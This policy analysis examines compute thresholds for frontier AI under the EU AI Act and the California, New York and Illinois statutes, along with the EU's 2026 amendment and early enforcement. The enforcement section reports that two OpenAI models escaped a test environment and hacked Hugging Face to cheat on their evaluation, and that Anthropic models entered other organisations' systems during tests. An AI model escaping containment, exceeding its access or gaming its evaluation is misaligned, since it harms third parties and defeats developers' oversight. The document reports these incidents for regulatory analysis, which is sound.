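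Other measures are closer to what regulators care about, but they are available late or are hard to obtain. Capability tests need a trained model, and the number of users is unknown until release. "Effective compute" adjusts the total for better training methods, but this requires measuring how much better they are. Heim and Koessler therefore defend the threshold only as an initial filter. They argue that regulators should use it to choose which models to look at, and that the safeguards those models need should then depend on test results.

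The EU uses its threshold roughly as a first filter. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and the European Commission can also classify a model below that threshold as posing a systemic risk. The state laws depend more on compute. Under them, a model just below 10^26 isn't a frontier model, whatever it can do, so the argument that compute is a first filter doesn't really justify how they use it.

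### Two numbers and their copies

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of safety tests. No known model had used that much compute at the time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, lists xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first to do so. The order also set a threshold for data centres capable of 10^20 operations a second, which at full speed would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days.

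The order's drafters meant these figures to be temporary. Caputo (2025) points out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the Commerce Department was supposed to replace them with its own definitions. Instead, President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The EU chose its threshold differently. Its negotiators had built the AI Act around particular uses of AI, but ChatGPT appeared before they finished. According to the think tank CERRE (2025), they then added a parallel set of rules for general-purpose models and used compute to identify the riskiest. Erben and colleagues think the negotiators probably chose 10^25 operations to catch models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones of the time. That is plausible, since Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25. The EU's threshold was therefore below the compute used for the best existing models, unlike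 the earlier US threshold, which was above that of every existing model.

The American threshold, 10^26, stayed in use after the order that introduced it ended. Federal export rules from early 2025, called the AI Diffusion Framework, used it to define the models they controlled. California adopted it in September 2025, New York in December and Illinois in July 2026. It is the same figure as in Biden's order, according to a legal summary on Mondaq.

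According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the bill that New York legislators first passed combined the 10^26 threshold with a test of whether the computing had cost more than $100 million. It also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. The governor reportedly threatened a veto unless California's text replaced the whole bill. The compromise dropped the cost test and the coverage of distilled models, added a test based on the developer's revenue, and kept 10^26. Illinois then modelled its law on California's, and by this point the best available reason for choosing 10^26 was that other states had already chosen it.

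Later laws copied the 10^26 threshold from Biden's 2023 order, but its role changed. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, so the frontier moved by a factor of roughly 14 between the order and California's law. To stay as far ahead of the frontier as it was in 2023, the threshold would have had to rise to about 1.4 × 10^27. California kept it at 10^26, which Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26, had already passed. That suited a law for existing companies, but a temporary trigger for reports on future models now set the scope of a permanent statute.

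### What counts towards the total

The EU counts the "cumulative" computation used for training. Under a recital in the Act, which guides interpretation, this covers everything meant to improve the model before release, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Pre-training is the long first stage of training on huge amounts of text, and fine-tuning is further training on selected examples. California counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. New York adopted California's definition of a covered model.

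In 2024, Heim and Koessler argued against counting the later stages of training. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of, so measuring it did not seem worth the effort. Companies then released reasoning models, which get much of their ability from later training. In 2025, the study by Erben, Heim and two colleagues recommended counting all computation that contributes directly to the released model's parameters, unless there is a clear reason to exclude it.

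The definition of training compute matters a great deal with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training reinforces whatever led to good answers. Suppose the model generates ten tokens for every one it is trained on. Generating the ten takes 10 × 2N = 20N operations, and training on the one takes 6N. A developer that applied the 6ND formula only to the training tokens would report 6N of the 26N operations, less than a quarter of the total. On a plain reading, the EU's recital covers both generation and training.

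The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the worked example, that would be 1.2 × 10^25 operations, more than the EU's threshold for an entire model. Few companies will modify a model on that scale, so a company can usually make even substantial changes without taking on a provider's duties.

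### Drift in two directions

Developers now have at least four ways to make models more capable without using more training compute, so the thresholds can miss capable models.

Better training methods can let a model perform as well as one trained with more compute. To check its estimates, Epoch AI predicted the training compute of several models from their test scores alone. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B had used 7.9 × 10^24 operations, below the EU's threshold, but it scored like a model that had used 1.5 × 10^25, above the threshold. Such predictions are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so this one result is suggestive at best. Falling prices for using AI models don't show that training methods have improved, since cheaper chips and smaller models can lower the cost of each answer even if training compute stays the same.

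Reinforcement learning and other work after pre-training can also add a lot of capability for a small share of the compute. Heim and Koessler cite 2023 estimates that such work can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. At the top of that range, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the EU's threshold, would perform like one trained with 1.8 × 10^26, well above the American threshold. The estimates predate reasoning models and may be too low for current methods.

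Reasoning models also use more computation on each answer, and none of that is training. A developer can improve a model's answers by letting it work for longer, without adding to the training compute counted under the law. The effect is large enough that Epoch AI declined to estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from their scores. Caputo doubts that the EU's phrase about cumulative training compute can be read to cover this kind of reasoning.

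Distillation moves capability below the threshold more directly. A model with 20 billion parameters might learn from 10 trillion tokens, one trillion of them written by the 400-billion-parameter model from earlier. Training the small model would take 1.2 × 10^24 operations. The large model would use another 8 × 10^23 to write its trillion tokens, bringing the total to 2 × 10^24, a fifth of the EU's threshold. The small model would cross that threshold only if the law also counted the 3.6 × 10^25 operations used to train the large model. New York's original bill addressed this by naming distilled models, but the final law doesn't.

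Caputo attributed most of this to diminishing returns from pre-training, citing reports from late 2024 and early 2025 that larger runs had disappointed. But the argument holds even if pre-training keeps improving models, because the other methods let a model below the threshold do what once required a model above it.

As compute grows, more models cross the threshold, including some that are no longer near the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts how many models will exceed each threshold, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) does the same for notable models only. In the table, the 2026 forecast for 10^26 comes from Epoch AI and the others come from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*.

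| | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Count, end of 2024 | 24 | 0 |
| Count, mid-2025 | 33 | 2 |
| Median forecast, end of 2026 | about 77 | about 30 |
| Median forecast, end of 2028 | 165 | 81 |

For 10^25, the forecast has held up so far. It implied 23 models at the end of 2024 and 45 a year later, and the mid-2025 count of 33 is about halfway between. That count is now well out of date, and Epoch AI couldn't rule out another 22 models, though it thought they were below the threshold. The count for 10^26 is less certain, because it consists of Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4, and eight of the 33 models had no numerical compute estimate.

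The 10^26 forecast is also much less certain. Epoch AI's range for the start of 2027 was about 10 to 80 models. According to the Mondaq summary from July 2026, "only a handful" of models exceed the threshold, which would put the true number towards the bottom of that range. But the summary doesn't list them, and developers seldom publish their training compute.

The text of the EU's threshold hasn't changed, but it no longer picks out only the most advanced models. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the roughly 77 models the threshold now covers can't all meet that definition. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to pick out only the top 10 to 20. Meanwhile, some efficient models that would have been near the frontier in 2023 stay below the threshold. Much of this change happened before August 2026,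 when the Commission could first enforce the rules.

There is still little evidence of drift in the state laws. They are about a year old at most, and legislators knew that existing models would be covered. If the forecasts are right, these laws will have the same problem in two or three years.

### Who may change the number

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the EU's threshold when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does so by delegated act, a kind of secondary law that changes details without reopening the whole statute. The article gives algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as examples of developments to respond to. Better algorithms make smaller training runs more dangerous, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But if the regulator can examine only a few models properly, there is also a reason to raise it, because better hardware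 lets more companies exceed it.

Erben and colleagues recommend a threshold of 10^26, reviewed twice a year. They also consider one that adjusts automatically, for example to one tenth of the largest known training run, which would have been 4.6 × 10^25 after Grok-3. But then a developer couldn't be sure whether a planned model would be covered, and leading companies could shift the threshold by choosing what to disclose.

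If the threshold were raised to 10^26, only two of the 25 models with compute estimates in Epoch AI's count would have remained on the list. The higher threshold would also exclude models that newer training methods have made more capable than expected from their compute, and the Commission would then have to find and classify these one at a time.

The threshold hasn't changed so far. In 2025, the Commission planned to brief EU governments on an update, according to MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. That November, it proposed changes to several of the EU's digital laws. CCIA, an industry group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained to Euronews (2025) that the package had missed the chance to raise an "outdated" threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports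 that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for that year. By April, experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission still hadn't committed to one, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

In the American states, the threshold is part of the statute, so changing it normally takes another statute. California's Department of Technology has to recommend each year whether to update the definition, but the legislature decides. New York's Department of Financial Services can write regulations to implement the state's law and may consider extra reporting duties, but a power to implement a law doesn't usually include changing a figure in it.

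### Copied, but probably not locked in

The choice of 10^26 looks contingent. In the same few months of 2023, two governments with access to much the same research chose thresholds that differed by a factor of ten. If the research had supported a single figure, their choices would probably have been closer. Each threshold was then used only on its own side of the Atlantic, which suggests that American legislators were following an American precedent rather than working out the right level themselves.

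New York provides the best evidence that an earlier law limited a later one, because its legislature dropped provisions it had already passed so that its law would match California's. Both texts already used 10^26, so the number didn't change. The provisions New York dropped were the cost test and the coverage of distilled models, which might have made up for the weaknesses of a compute threshold. Few specialists work on the question, which also helps the number survive. Heim, for instance, co-wrote both the best-known defence of compute thresholds and the Commission's study on how to set them, so shared advisers could explain some of the similarity between laws.

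Other rules have started to depend on the European number. The European Commission uses a lower compute figure, 10^23, to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives a third of 10^25 as the fallback for the one-third rule when the modified model has systemic risk. If the threshold rose to 10^26, the Commission would have to decide whether to raise the fallback too. That would be a nuisance, but the Commission wrote the guidelines and can revise them, so it is not a large obstacle to raising the threshold.

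The federal government abandoned the number easily. After the 2023 order was revoked, a June 2026 executive order on frontier models included no compute figure and left the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models it covers. The new regime is voluntary, though, which weakens this as evidence that such numbers are easy to abandon. A company that could be fined would have more reason to insist on a number it can calculate in advance.

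Path dependence is therefore plausible for 10^26 in the state laws, where each copy gives the next legislature another reason to choose the same figure, but nobody has shown lock-in. The EU's threshold seems to have persisted mainly because the Commission hasn't decided what to do about it, which is hard because there are good reasons both to raise it and to lower it. California's first recommendations on its own definition are due by 1 January 2027. If the legislature chose a different number while New York and Illinois kept the old one, the resulting trouble for developers would be the first direct measure of how hard it is for a state to leave 10^26.

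## The European Union: model rules added to a product-safety law

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is in the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, which the European Commission had not planned when it proposed the Act in April 2021. The Commission had modelled its proposal on EU product-safety law, which covers goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices.

1. The statute sets general requirements. For example, a machine must have safe controls, but the statute doesn't describe them.
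2. European standards bodies turn the requirements into technical standards. A manufacturer that follows the standards gets a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities assume its product meets the requirements unless they can show otherwise.
3. The manufacturer checks its product against the requirements before selling it. For some riskier products, an independent testing organisation, called a notified body, has to do the checking.
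4. Once the product is on sale, market surveillance authorities can inspect it, order changes or recall it.

To fit AI into this scheme, the Commission classified systems by purpose. Its *AI Act* overview lists software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan as high-risk, and most of the duties apply to high-risk systems. According to EUbusiness, none apply to a spam filter, even if it uses much the same technology as the CV sorter.

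A general-purpose model has no single intended use. If a company with ten employees had built a CV sorter on top of a large language model, the 2021 proposal would have made the company the provider of a high-risk system, responsible for documenting training data it had never seen. The model's developer had the data but would have had few duties or none, because it hadn't built the model for hiring. The proposal also dealt poorly with dangers that don't depend on a listed use, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

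### How the model chapter got in

The Commission's proposal needed the agreement of the European Parliament and of the Council, where national governments vote. The Council took up general-purpose AI first. In late 2021, Slovenia, then its chair, suggested leaving such systems largely outside the law. France, the next chair, moved the text toward covering them. The Council settled its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It wanted to apply adapted versions of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that someone might use for a high-risk purpose, but left the Commission to work out the details later. A developer could avoid these duties by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions.

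The Council was still trying to fit the models into the product categories, but the Parliament largely gave up on that. In June 2023, it voted for a separate set of duties on "foundation models", which would apply whatever the model was for. Developers would have to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, control the quality of their training data and register their models in an EU database.

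By the autumn, negotiators were discussing lighter duties for most models and heavier ones for the most powerful. France, Germany and Italy then objected to any binding rules on models. In a joint paper in November 2023, they argued that the risk came from applications rather than the underlying technology. They proposed codes of conduct instead, with no sanctions at first. France and Germany each had a promising model developer, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and both companies had lobbied against the rules. The three governments' position suited these companies, but it was also the closest to the logic of the original proposal.

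The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, after three days of talks. It imposed binding duties on models, as the Parliament wanted. In a concession to the resisting governments, it set the compute threshold for the heavier duties high enough to spare most developers. Developers could use a code to comply with the law, but not as a substitute for it.

### What the chapter requires

Since August 2025, every provider of a general-purpose model has had four main duties. It must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. The second duty gives the ten-person company in the example a right to information it could previously only ask for. Providers of open-source models can be exempt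 from the first two duties, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

Providers of models with systemic risk must do more. They have to:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- report serious incidents; and
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names risks including weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

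These duties are so broad that a company told to "assess and reduce the systemic risks" learns very little about which tests to run or when to stop. Product-safety laws normally leave these details to technical standards, but none existed for frontier models, so the Act provided for a code of practice to serve until they did.

### A voluntary code attached to binding duties

Independent experts drafted the code in consultation with companies, researchers and civil society, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began to apply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk, and companies that follow it adopt a safety framework and, in most cases, have outsiders evaluate their models.

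Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must meet the duties behind it either way. A company that signs can cite the code as its way of meeting them, and the Commission then mainly checks whether the company is doing what the code describes. A company that doesn't sign must find another adequate method and explain it to the Commission. The code therefore works as a default, and a company that departs from it mostly faces extra work and uncertainty.

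Following the code doesn't guarantee that a company has complied with the law. The amending law of July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and specifies that they give no presumption of conformity. It also removed the Commission's power under the original Act to approve the code through an implementing act, a type of secondary law that could have given the code general validity across the EU. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate, and companies may rely on a code that passes.

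According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, which had opposed binding rules two years earlier. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, "most of the relevant providers" of the most advanced models have signed the code and are implementing it.

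Meta's refusal shows that a large developer can decline the code without having to leave the European market. How much the refusal hurts Meta will depend on how strictly the Commission judges Meta's alternative to the code, and the Commission has not made any such judgment public.

### The 2026 amendment

In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's high-risk rules as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. The Parliament and the Council adopted the change on 8 July 2026. It took effect on 27 July, six days before many of the high-risk duties would have started.

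| Rules | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | August 2026 | December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
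| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The amendment also made parts of the Act stricter. From December 2026, it bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. It loosened other requirements. For example, companies must still support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure any particular level of it.

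The largest change for frontier developers is in the powers of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the model rules. The AI Office is now solely responsible for most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model or belongs to the same corporate group as the developer. It also supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. It can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy and seal its records, and make its promises binding. It can penalize a company that refuses to cooperate by up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover for each day of delay. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) compares these powers to those of European competition regulators.

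However, the new powers cover AI systems, meaning the products people use, and not the models themselves. The AI Office could inspect OpenAI's European premises over a suspected breach by ChatGPT. For a suspected breach of the duties on the underlying model, it would have to use the powers in the model chapter. Those powers let it demand documents, evaluate the model, require changes or restrict sales, but not inspect premises. The Commission can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

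The gap may be smaller in practice. The amendment limits the use of information from inspections to the purposes of the AI Act, which also contains the model duties. An inspection that began with ChatGPT could therefore probably produce evidence about the model. A court might still object if the AI Office used a complaint about a product as a pretext.

### Late standards and the rules that needed them

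Legislators postponed the high-risk rules mainly because the technical standards weren't ready. Many national authorities weren't ready either. Under the Act, a hospital software company's system would have to be accurate and robust, but no standard specified how accurate, or how to test for robustness. Although the Act was in force, companies couldn't easily comply with it until the standards were finished.

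According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Commission originally proposed tying the start of the high-risk duties to the readiness of the standards, with December 2027 as the latest date for some systems. The legislators chose fixed dates instead. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) therefore warns companies not to count on another extension. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, and they keep a slow standards committee from delaying the law. But if the standards are late again, the EU will have to apply the rules without them or amend the Act a second time.

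The model chapter kept to its timetable. Its code was also late, by more than two months, but was published before the duties took effect. This suggests that general duties can take effect on time if something quick and provisional supplies the detail. But this is only one comparison, and the two sets of rules differed in other ways. The high-risk duties fall on thousands of companies in dozens of industries, while only about ten companies build the most advanced models. The model duties had also applied for almost a year when the legislators voted, so postponing them would have meant suspending law that companies were already following.

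The code is supposed to be temporary. Once a European standard for general-purpose models exists, companies that follow it will get the presumption of conformity that the code doesn't give them, so they will have a good reason to switch. But by then the signatories will have built their safety frameworks and reports around the code, and the AI Office will have spent years assessing them against it. The standard's writers will probably start from the code's text, because anything else would mean extra work for nearly everyone involved.

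### What industry and civil society made of the delay

In July 2025, executives from dozens of European firms, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to delay both the high-risk rules and the model rules by two years. The amendment gave them 16 months for high-risk uses and a year for regulated products, but did not delay the model rules. Business lawyers have mostly told their clients not to relax. An article in the National Law Review describes the extra time as welcome but calls the amendment "far from a regulatory pause".

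In November 2025, more than 120 civil society organisations opposed the Commission's wider plans for digital law, which they saw as a rollback of fundamental rights. The legislators maintain that the amendment doesn't reduce the level of protection, but that is hard to accept for the period of the delay. Someone unfairly rejected by a CV sorter in early 2027 won't have the protection the original Act would have given them, although anti-discrimination laws still apply. The better defence of the delay is that the protection would have been patchy anyway without standards or working authorities.

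On frontier models, safety groups have concentrated on enforcement. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about, for example, compute use and test results. Some businesses also want more enforcement. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained to Tech Policy Press that Europe had responded with "silence" to the first known autonomous intrusion by an AI agent (*Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*).

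Both sides can find support in the text, because the amendment treats the two halves of the Act differently. It gives companies that use AI in hiring or medicine more time to comply, while frontier developers get no extra time and face a stronger regulator.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office is stronger but still small. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission's powers began on 2 August, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A few weeks earlier, Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 people at the office worked on AI safety, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Lawfare cites a Pour Demain report that recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The amendment requires adequate resources for the AI Office but leaves the amount to the normal budget process.

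The AI Office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent scientists. Since 10 August, it has had detailed rules for its investigations. The rules, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, cover how a provider must give access to its model, how the Commission picks outside experts and how a company can answer the case against it. Even so, the Commission says its first choice is to use informal "compliance dialogues".

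Within a month, it had turned to formal requests for information. A legal note on Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had already reported them on 26 August. The note also says that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data alone. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that about 10 companies received questions on safety and about 20 on copyright. Her figures together roughly match Borak's total of more than 30, so the Mondaq note probably gives the total as the figure for one group.

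The safety questions covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The copyright questions went to companies that hadn't published a training summary or taken part in the informal dialogues. A company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million.

The hardest questions concern events that predate the powers. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on their evaluation. Anthropic then disclosed that some of its models had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies told the Commission before telling the public, according to officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They also voluntarily handed over documents.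 The AI Office found these insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which relies on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

By November, the Commission had sent the two companies more questions, Uuk reports. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment and security. It also asked about signs that new models are becoming harder to monitor. So far, the public record of enforcement consists of questions, with no fine and no finding that a developer broke the rules. That isn't surprising after four months, and a unit of 36 people has good reason to let companies explain much of this themselves. But until the AI Office checks some of the answers by testing a model itself, it will depend on the companies to answer honestly.

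### What the model rules inherited from product law

The dispute over the July incidents comes directly from the Act's origins in product-safety law, which applies when a company puts a product on the market and mostly leaves earlier work to the company. The Act therefore exempts research, testing and development before release. That exemption suits ordinary products, which can't break into another company by themselves during testing. According to Constantin, several lawyers argue that it puts the testing of AI models beyond the Act's reach.

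The Commission disagrees, at least in part. One of its officials told reporters that it wouldn't apply the rules during testing but would once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* predicts that this broad reading will lead to legal battles. If the courts accepted it, the Commission would be using a rule about selling products to regulate how developers contain them.

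Even then, the rule would be poorly suited to preventing loss of control, or, in Howlett and Rayner's terms, not congruent with that goal. On the official's reading, the duties most likely to prevent an escape, those on security and risk assessment, would apply to an unreleased model only after it had escaped. The problem is smaller for models already on sale, whose providers have continuing duties. Stan describes one of the escaped OpenAI models as the company's flagship. If OpenAI was already selling it in Europe, the exemption for work before release would be a weak defence.

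The release date also affects when companies must comply. They have until August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025, so a company can have different duties for two of its models at the same time. The amendment treats high-risk systems even more like physical goods. If a company lawfully sells one "unit" of a system before the rules start, it can keep selling identical units without complying, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This approach makes sense for lifts but is odd for software sold as an online service, and it rewards companies for launching early.

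Intended use also remains central outside the model chapter. The amendment narrowed the definition of a safety component, which helps decide whether AI in a product is high-risk, and tied it to the provider's intended purpose. But the new ban on intimate images can cover a system whose provider never meant it to make them, if anyone could foreseeably get them from it without much technical skill and the safeguards are inadequate. The legislators evidently found intended use a poor guide when a general tool could do obvious harm.

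### Easy to postpone, harder to rebuild

The model chapter is a clear case of layering. The amendment displaced some dates and a few powers, and added another layer on top.

The amendment is also decent evidence against lock-in, but only for the parts of the Act it changed. Less than eight months after the Commission proposed it, the EU had moved the start of the Act's largest set of duties. Companies that had prepared early lost some of the benefit, but that loss wasn't enough to stop the change. The legislators made something close to a switching-cost calculation, judging that keeping the old date without standards in place would cost companies more than the date was worth.

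The basic design has faced no such test. Nobody in the 2026 negotiations seriously tried to take frontier models out of the product-safety law and give them their own statute. Legislators instead used the existing design to strengthen the AI Office. They gave it the powers of a market surveillance authority, largely by reference to a 2019 regulation on product checks, which was quicker than inventing a new kind of regulator. Avoiding that set-up work also makes the next addition more likely to follow the same design.

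Path dependence is therefore plausible for the design, and the negotiations of 2022 and 2023 show that real alternatives existed for the model rules. The product-safety approach itself may have been less accidental, because the EU based both the original Act and the amendment on its treaty power to harmonise internal market rules. It has no comparable general power over public safety, and national security remains with the member states. A Commission starting from scratch in 2023, with ChatGPT already in use, would still have had strong legal reasons to treat AI models as something companies place on a market.

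## California, New York and Illinois: one statute copied and extended

The EU has one law for all its members, but the US Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI. California, New York and Illinois have therefore each passed their own, based on much the same text.

California's first attempt, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, asked far more of developers than the law the state eventually adopted. *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reports that it covered companies whose models cost more than $100 million to train and required them to run safety tests. It also covered anyone who spent $10 million or more on modifying such a model, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Developers had to be able to switch off any model they directly controlled. They also had to send safety plans to the attorney general, who could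 hold them liable if a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill also placed duties on companies that supplied the computing power, and would have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee the field.

In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Newsom (2024) agreed that developers should have to adopt safety protocols. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

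Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year later. It kept the written safety plan and the attorney general's role as enforcer, but dropped the off switch, the board, the liability for harm and the duties on computing suppliers. The attorney general can fine a company for breaking its own plan, but can't use SB 53 to make it pay for harm its model caused. Like SB 1047, SB 53 applies only to very large models, and it puts its main duties only on companies with high revenue, so Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 applies at least as strongly to SB 53. He probably signed it because its duties were lighter.

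### The expert report and the early internet

Between the two bills, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to lead a study of how California should govern frontier AI. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025) took no position on any bill. It recommended that companies publish more about their models, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that developers report serious incidents. It also called for outsiders to check companies' claims, an approach it called "trust but verify".

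SB 53 follows most of this advice, and its preamble cites the report. The law is weakest on verification, because companies must describe how they use outside assessors but don't have to hire any. The study's three leaders described the law as a move towards their principles (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

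Bommasani and colleagues also argued from path dependence, using the early internet as their example. Engineers designed its first protocols for a small community of people who trusted one another. Researchers were already worried about security by 1976, when one article reported 339 computer crimes from a single year, with an average loss of $544,000. In 1988, a graduate student named Robert Tappan Morris released a worm that infected 5–10% of all connected machines within a day. The authorities prosecuted Morris but did not fix the design. By the time the network was commercial and many companies and users depended on it, the flaws "had effectively become locked in". Bommasani and colleagues concluded that governments should act early on AI, while a policy window (a period when reform is politically possible) is open.

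The evidence for lock-in is incomplete even for the internet. Bommasani and colleagues estimate consumers' losses at 0.9% to 4.1% of GDP a year, roughly what a more secure design might have saved, but they don't estimate what switching would have cost.

The analogy only partly applies to law. A computer that stops using the common protocol can't communicate with the others, so no one can switch alone. But a state that changes its AI law can still enforce it, and the main drawback is that companies have to comply with two sets of rules. Legislatures can also move quickly, as New York did when it repealed and replaced its whole frontier AI law 14 weeks after the governor signed it.

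Tobacco regulation, which the same report also covers, is a better precedent. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on cigarette packets. Tobacco companies had lobbied for the single line and fought stronger proposals, such as a South Dakota bill to add a skull and crossbones. The weak federal rule persisted because it had powerful defenders and overrode stronger state efforts, and both could happen with AI.

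Bommasani and colleagues also advised states to harmonise their laws, to spare developers the cost of complying with different ones. But if every state tries to match the others, the first to act has a large influence on the rest, so this advice strengthens the effect they warned about.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 defines two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. GovBuddy's *SB 53* has the full text.

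Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, covering basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and they must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers.

Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework. Their reports on new models must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. They must give their safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, with monthly updates on what the company is doing about them.

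A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight; or
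- evades the control of its developer or user.

The single-incident condition excludes large losses that add up across unrelated incidents. If a model carried out 100 unrelated thefts of $20 million each, the damage would total $2 billion, but none of the thefts would count as catastrophic.

The $500 million revenue test also has some odd effects. Suppose a start-up raises $3 billion from investors, trains a frontier model and earns $80 million in its first year. It doesn't need a framework because it isn't a large frontier developer. If its revenue first passes $500 million in 2026, it becomes one in January 2027. A Google subsidiary with no revenue of its own would qualify straight away, because the test counts the whole group's revenue.

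SB 53's civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers. The start-up must report a critical safety incident, but it faces no fine under the law if it doesn't. Employees can still sue over retaliation. New York and Illinois also copied the restriction to large developers in their penalties for missed reports.

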